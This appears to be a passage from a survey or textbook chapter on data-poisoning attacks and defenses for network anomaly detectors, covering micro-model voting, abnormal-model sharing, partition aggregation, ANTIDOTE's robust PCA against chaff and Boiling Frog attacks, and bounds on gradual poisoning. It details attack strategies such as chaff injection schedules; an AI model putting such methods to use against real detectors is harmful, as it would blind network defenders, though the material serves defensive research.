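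The 2009 system also updates itself. It holds 25 micro-models covering about 75 hours, and each new one replaces the oldest. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues tested it on www1 traffic from months later. A model that never updated raised alarms on about 7% of the new traffic, while the updating version's alarm rate fell back below 1% as it adjusted.

### An attack in every slice

Updating helps a patient attacker. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.35, an attacker has to get attack traffic into 65 of 100 three-hour slices, which takes 195 hours. With 25 slices, the attacker needs only 17, or about 51 hours. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledged that their system cannot distinguish such a slow attack from a legitimate change in traffic, although the attacker would have to know or guess the system's settings.

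In the 2008 work, Cretu and colleagues tested the extreme case by putting a packet from one of the four attack families into every slice and into the traffic used for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false positive rate hardly changed, so an operator would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

This attack takes a long time but very little traffic. Since one copy of an exploit in the training data is enough to make Anagram miss it, one packet every three hours could poison all 100 micro-models. On www1 that would be roughly one packet in 23,000, far below the 1% of messages that the attacks on SpamBayes used. But a brief flood of the same packet would poison only one or two slices. Weighting the vote by packets somewhat weakens this protection against floods, because extra packets give a poisoned slice more weight.

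Varying the exploit's code, known as polymorphism, doesn't help the attacker. Cretu and colleagues used a tool called CLET to generate 2,100 versions of an attack's code, put 20 in each slice and added the last 100 to the traffic for the micro-models to judge. The variation kept the micro-models from learning the attack in this test. On average, 82% of the n-grams in the last 100 versions were unfamiliar, so every micro-model rejected all 100.

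Ciocarlie suggested that a single site could catch a persistent attack by sending the shadow sensor either a random sample of training packets or only the packets that the micro-models classify with the least confidence. The thesis includes no tests of either idea.

### Sharing abnormal models between sites

Cretu and colleagues' main defense against an attack that saturates one site's training data was to have sites exchange abnormal models. The same attack may appear only briefly at another site, where the vote will put it in the abnormal set. The poisoned site can then use the other site's abnormal model to remove the attack from its own normal model. Normal models would be of little use to other sites, since each site's ordinary traffic is different.

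A site can do the removal in two ways. Direct differencing deletes from the local model every n-gram that also occurs in another site's abnormal model. Indirect differencing drops every training packet that matches any other site's abnormal model, then trains a new model on the rest. The indirect method also works for sensors like Payl, whose statistical models have no separate pieces to delete.

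To compare the two methods, Cretu and colleagues poisoned one host at a time with each of the four attack families while the other two hosts stayed clean. Both methods brought Anagram's detection back to 100% in every case. The table uses the false positive rates from Ciocarlie's thesis, which lowered the 2008 figure for direct differencing on lists from 0.48% to 0.16%.

| Host | Detection while poisoned | False positives, direct | False positives, indirect | Time, direct | Time, indirect |
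|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 45% | 0.23% | 0.10% | 14 seconds | 33 minutes |
| www | 52% | 0.70% | 0.26% | 26 seconds | 29 minutes |
| lists | 48% | 0.16% | 0.10% | 17 seconds | 11 minutes |

Direct differencing is fast but crude. On www1 it deleted about 65,000 n-grams, many of them presumably harmless fragments that were rare on another server. Indirect differencing deleted about 230 and left the false positive rate unchanged. A site that retrains every few days can easily spare the half hour that indirect differencing takes, so the direct method makes sense mainly in an emergency.

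The experiment assumed that the other hosts had seen the attack and filtered it out. Cretu and colleagues argued that an attacker would need great resources to saturate every collaborating site at once. But an attacker who sends an exploit to only one site doesn't need to saturate the others, because none of them will have the exploit in an abnormal model.

A dishonest collaborator could also use the exchange for an availability attack. If it sent an abnormal model full of the victim's ordinary traffic, the victim would delete that traffic from its normal model and start raising alarms about it. Chung and Mok got a similar result from Autograph. Cretu and colleagues left this problem to future work on reputation systems, and pointed out that an attacker might take over an honest member after it joins. A site could have its shadow sensor check any packet on which its own model and a collaborator's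 disagree, which would protect legitimate requests but would require more computation.

### Later tests and similar defenses

The method has transferred poorly to other kinds of data. Suciu and colleagues tested it against the same targeted attacks they used to test RONI. On their data-breach predictor, which uses measurements over time, it reversed 55% of the successful attacks and left performance at 91% of its original level. On the predictor of software exploits, it found the poison but rejected so much good data that performance fell to a third of its original level, and it reversed no attacks. On the malware detector, it rejected the entire training set. They could not use it on images because the images had no reliable timestamps.

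More recent defenses also split the training data and take a vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the data into *k* parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that maps each example to a number. They train one classifier on each part and decide each prediction by majority vote. Adding or removing one training example can change only one classifier. If 160 of 250 classifiers vote for one label and 90 for another, an attacker has to switch at least 35 votes to close the gap, which requires adding or removing at least 35 examples. On one set of images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the predictions would withstand more than 500 insertions or deletions.

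Micro-model voting offers no such guarantee, and it uses the vote to clean the data for one final model. The two methods also protect against different attackers. Thousands of varied attack examples within one hour would reach only one or two of the micro-models' time slices but nearly every one of Levine and Feizi's hash partitions. A hundred examples spread over two weeks could poison every micro-model but still be too few to overturn a large majority among Levine and Feizi's classifiers.

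*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends Levine and Feizi's design by using each example in several overlapping subsets. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies a version of the design for attackers who can change only the labels. In that version, all the classifiers can share features learned from the whole unlabeled data set, so each needs less data of its own.

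Small partitions are still a problem, as short time slices were for Cretu and colleagues. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks of linked items, where an attacker can alter both labels and links. On the smaller data sets, which allow only a few partitions, the method could guarantee almost no predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

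## Limiting the pull of extreme data: ANTIDOTE

The operator of an internet provider's backbone, which carries traffic between cities, wants to know when traffic in one stream suddenly surges. This can happen when someone floods a victim with traffic to knock it offline (a denial-of-service attack). A detector of such surges trains on total volumes, so a defense can't test individual messages or packets or remove them by vote. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead changed the statistics that the detector uses.

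### A detector built on principal components

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the original detector in 2004. It looks for surges in flows, where a flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves at another. Operators can't easily measure each flow, but they can measure the total volume on each link. If $q_t$ lists the volumes of all the flows in time slot *t*, the link volumes are

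$$x_t = R\,q_t$$

where the matrix *R* has a 1 wherever a flow crosses a link and a 0 elsewhere.

Rubinstein and colleagues used 2004 data from Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites. The network had 144 flows, counting those from a site to itself. Its 54 links included 30 one-way links between sites, plus one entry link and one exit link at each site. The data contain one reading every five minutes, or 2,016 a week.

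Each reading is a list of 54 numbers, but those numbers tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which they vary most. It subtracts the mean reading $\hat c$ and then chooses unit vectors one at a time, each perpendicular to the earlier ones:

$$v_k = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1,\; w \perp v_1,\dots,v_{k-1}} \; \sum_t \big(w^\top (x_t - \hat c)\big)^2$$

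On Abilene, four directions capture most of the variation. The detector treats the space they span as normal. Whatever part of a reading lies outside that space is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm if the residual is too large:

$$r_t = (I - VV^\top)(x_t - \hat c), \qquad \text{alarm if } \|r_t\|^2 > Q_\beta$$

The columns of *V* are the chosen directions. The threshold $Q_\beta$, known as the Q-statistic, is the level that a fraction β of ordinary readings would exceed if the residuals were normally distributed.

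### How chaff turns a flood into normal traffic

PCA picks the directions with the most variance, which is calculated from squared deviations, so a few large readings can determine which directions it picks. Suppose a detector watches two links and keeps one direction. Volume varies with a standard deviation of 10 on link A and, independently, 2 on link B. PCA picks A, so a surge of 40 units on B goes entirely into the residual.

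Now an attacker adds 30 units of chaff (extra traffic meant to distort the model) to link B in a random quarter of the training slots. This raises B's average by only 7.5 units, but its variance rises from 4 to about 173, above A's 100. PCA now picks B as the normal direction, and the same surge of 40 leaves no residual. With 54 links and four directions, the change is usually less complete. The normal space rotates toward the flow that the attacker plans to use, so part of the later flood falls within that space and leaves no residual.

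This is a targeted integrity attack. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls customers or a router at the site where the flood will enter. The attacker can add traffic there but cannot delay or remove anyone else's, and cannot falsify the volume reports. They compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff in randomly chosen slots.
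- A locally informed attacker watches the volume $x_s(t)$ on the entry link and adds $\max\{0,\, x_s(t) - \alpha\}^{\theta}$, where α is usually the average volume and θ sets the strength. The busier the link already is, the more chaff goes in. Rubinstein and colleagues called this Add-More-If-Bigger.
- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

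No real attacker could have the last attacker's powers, but the case shows roughly how much damage poisoning could do. In Rubinstein and colleagues' approximate solution, the best plan put all the chaff on the flow that would later carry the flood, rather than on a larger flow that dominated the model and shared some of the same links.

For the main tests, they trained the detector on one week of August 2004 and simulated a flood on every flow in every slot of the following week, about 290,000 floods. They chose the two weeks on which the plain PCA detector missed the fewest attacks.

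Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues first reported results in 2008, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The false negative rate was 4% without poisoning and rose to 24% under Add-More-If-Bigger when the chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. In the 2009 study the rate rose somewhat more, from 3.67% to 28%, and to 38% for the globally informed attacker. The uninformed attacker was the least successful, and the globally informed attacker evaded the detector about 90% of the time with 30% extra traffic, although an operator would probably notice that much chaff.

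Changing the alarm threshold doesn't restore the detector's accuracy. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks detected against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. When the Add-More-If-Bigger attack added 20% extra traffic, the PCA detector's average curve was close to that of random guessing. Keeping more than four directions didn't help either, according to the 2008 report.

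### Boiling Frog attacks

The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, so an attacker can poison it gradually. In what Rubinstein and colleagues called a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Before retraining, the detector discards any slots it finds abnormal, but the small early amounts of chaff mostly get through, and each poisoned model makes the next week's chaff look more normal.

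When the chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, the PCA detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff under the slower schedules. Under the 15% schedule it rejected a good deal at first, but after a month it was accepting nearly as much as under the slower ones.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that attacks spread over several weeks need much less chaff but take moderately longer. The size of the saving depends on whether one measures the weekly increase in traffic or the total. Three successive weekly increases of 5% leave traffic about 16% above its starting level, while a single-week attack needed an increase of about 18% to reach the same evasion rate. The attacker's main advantage is that traffic does not rise sharply in any single week.

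These multi-week results come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector often did badly even without poisoning, so Rubinstein and colleagues generated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same. The attack still worked, even though steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector. Because the traffic was steady, however, nobody measured the attack under the kind of drift that makes weekly retraining necessary.

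### Replacing the variance

ANTIDOTE keeps the overall design and replaces the parts that extreme readings can move. Its measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\mathrm{MAD}(r_1,\dots,r_T) = \operatorname{median}_i \,\big|\, r_i - \operatorname{median}(r_1,\dots,r_T) \,\big|$$

The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3. The numbers' distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 1. If 100 replaces the 5, the last distance becomes 97 and the MAD is still 1, but the variance rises from 2 to 1,522.

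In the example with two links, link A's MAD is about 6.7. The chaff raises link B's MAD only from about 1.3 to 2.1, so a detector that maximizes MAD still picks A.

Extreme readings distort the mean as easily as the variance, so ANTIDOTE also replaces the mean with the spatial median when centering the data. The spatial median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings.

Finding the direction of greatest variance is a standard calculation, but no efficient exact method exists for the direction of greatest MAD. ANTIDOTE uses an approximation called PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It works as follows:

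1. Start with a candidate direction *w*.
2. For each link *j* in turn, tilt the candidate toward that link's axis $e_j$ by a grid of angles φ, giving $\cos(\varphi)\,w + \sin(\varphi)\,e_j$. Keep whichever direction gives the data the largest MAD.
3. Halve the range of angles and go round all the links again, for a set number of passes.
4. Remove the variation along the chosen direction from the data, then repeat the search for the next direction.

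The search itself adds no robustness. Rubinstein and colleagues tried several approximations of this kind, and PCA-GRID held up best against their attacks.

The new directions also need a new threshold. Ordinary PCA chooses the space that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so extreme readings shift the space toward themselves and leave fewer large residuals. PCA-GRID mostly ignores extreme readings, so they stay in the residuals and give them a long tail. The old threshold, based on the Q-statistic, assumes a bell curve and badly underestimated that tail, so it would have flagged far too much normal traffic. On the residuals of plain PCA, the old and new thresholds were nearly the same.

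ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, to the squared residuals. The fit uses their median *m* and their MAD, so extreme readings have little effect on it. For a target false alarm rate β below one half, the threshold is

$$Q_{L,\beta} = m + \frac{\mathrm{MAD}}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

At a rate of one in a thousand, this puts the threshold about 9 MADs above the median. A bell curve fitted to the same median and MAD would put it about 4.6 MADs above.

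### ANTIDOTE against plain PCA

Rubinstein and colleagues compared the detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Without poisoning, plain PCA scored slightly higher on average than ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE was already ahead when chaff had raised traffic by 5%. When the increase exceeded 20%, plain PCA's score was close to 0.5, while ANTIDOTE's had fallen relatively little.

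ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as plain PCA at every level of Add-More-If-Bigger chaff. At 10% extra traffic, that still implies a false negative rate of around 14%, nearly four times plain PCA's rate on clean data.

With 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE beat plain PCA on most of the 144 individual flows, often by a lot. Plain PCA did better on a few, but both detectors had areas under the ROC curve close to 1 on those flows. ANTIDOTE also removed a weakness unrelated to poisoning. Even when trained on clean data, plain PCA was consistently poor at detecting floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, because those flows lay close to its normal space. PCA-GRID did not have this problem, although both methods were moderately weak on one flow at Washington.

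ANTIDOTE also did well against slow poisoning. With traffic growing 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while plain PCA missed more than half. Faster poisoning worked for only a few weeks. As the chaff grew, ANTIDOTE flagged more of it as abnormal and dropped those time slots from the next week's training data, so part of its success here came from removing data.

The globally informed attack, the most damaging against plain PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Rubinstein and colleagues had optimized the attack against PCA, however, so this result is weaker evidence of ANTIDOTE's robustness than it appears. They left finding the best attack against ANTIDOTE as an open problem.

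The uninformed attack worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against plain PCA, because it shifts roughly half the readings by a constant amount, and no method of this kind can easily separate the genuine half from the shifted half. In the two-link example, an attacker who adds the 30 units in half the slots instead of a quarter raises link B's MAD to about 15, well above link A's 6.7, so the robust detector also picks B.

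The MAD can withstand having just under half the readings corrupted, but a backbone attacker can add chaff in every slot. In the tests, random chaff still did little damage compared with what the informed attacks did to plain PCA.

### Limits on gradual poisoning

Rubinstein and colleagues measured slow poisoning without proving a limit on it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved limits on such poisoning for the sphere detector that Barreno and colleagues had analyzed. They kept the earlier assumptions about what the attacker knows and which points the detector learns from.

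If the detector never forgets, the attacker's costs grow exponentially with distance, as before. If it keeps only *n* points and discards an old one for each new one, *i* attack points can move its center by

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

radii. With a window of 1,000 points, moving the center three radii takes 3,000 attack points instead of about 19,000. The formula is exact if each update removes the current average, and it holds on average if the detector drops a random point. Dropping the oldest point is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which should keep the data varied, but the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and faster in data with many dimensions.

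All this assumes that every new point comes from the attacker. The picture improves a great deal if the attacker supplies only a share ν of them. Each attack point pushes the center outward by 1/*n* of a radius. Each ordinary point pulls it back toward where it started, and the pull gets stronger as the center moves away. Push and pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so on average the center never moves further than

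$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can shift the center by about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The data that keeps arriving from other people limits the shift, so the detector can forget old data without losing protection.

Whether 0.05 radii is enough depends on how far outside the sphere the exploit lies. Kloft and Laskov ran tests on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute and 20 real exploits. The exploits needed shifts of 0.058 to 0.179 radii, which would require the attacker to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. Simulated attacks agreed well with the formula. For the most distant exploit, where the predicted minimum was 15.2%, an attacker with 14% of the traffic failed and one with 16% succeeded. Sending that much traffic would take substantial resources and be conspicuous on a busy site,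 but might not on a quiet one.

The bound also assumes that the detector goes on accepting all ordinary traffic. In practice a moving sphere starts to exclude some of it, and the excluded points no longer pull the center back. Kloft and Laskov's answer was to stop learning and return to a safe model if the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound then becomes

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

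With α at 0.5%, which the researchers found practical for their data, an attacker who controlled 5% of the traffic could shift the center by about 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

These guarantees do not extend to ANTIDOTE, because a backbone attacker alters readings rather than supplying a fixed share of them. They don't cover micro-model voting either. Kloft and Laskov pointed out that an attacker who knows the existing micro-models could create traffic that all of them accept and use it to poison the next one. A later dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimates the smallest number of poison points an attacker would need against each of three other standard methods.

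### Contamination without an attacker

Training data can also be bad by accident. In 2007 Ringberg and colleagues found that routing outages could distort the PCA detector's model of normal traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues thought ANTIDOTE might help with outages too, but did not test this.

More recent work on this problem comes from machine maintenance, where early signs of wear can easily end up in data that engineers believe to be normal. Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, compared methods designed for contaminated data with ordinary detectors on records from computer servers, truck air-pressure systems, ship engines and bearings. One of the methods, a robust autoencoder, uses an idea from a later form of robust PCA. It splits the data into a part that a neural network can compress and a sparse remainder meant to capture outliers.

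The special methods could improve detection when clean training data was unavailable, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the data set. The gains were largest on measurements over time, and they required much more computation. Donné and colleagues also found that the harm depended on both the number of anomalies and their distribution. Someone poisoning a detector can choose the most damaging distribution, while bearing faults follow the physics of wear, so a method's score on worn bearings is a poor guide to how well it would work against chaff.
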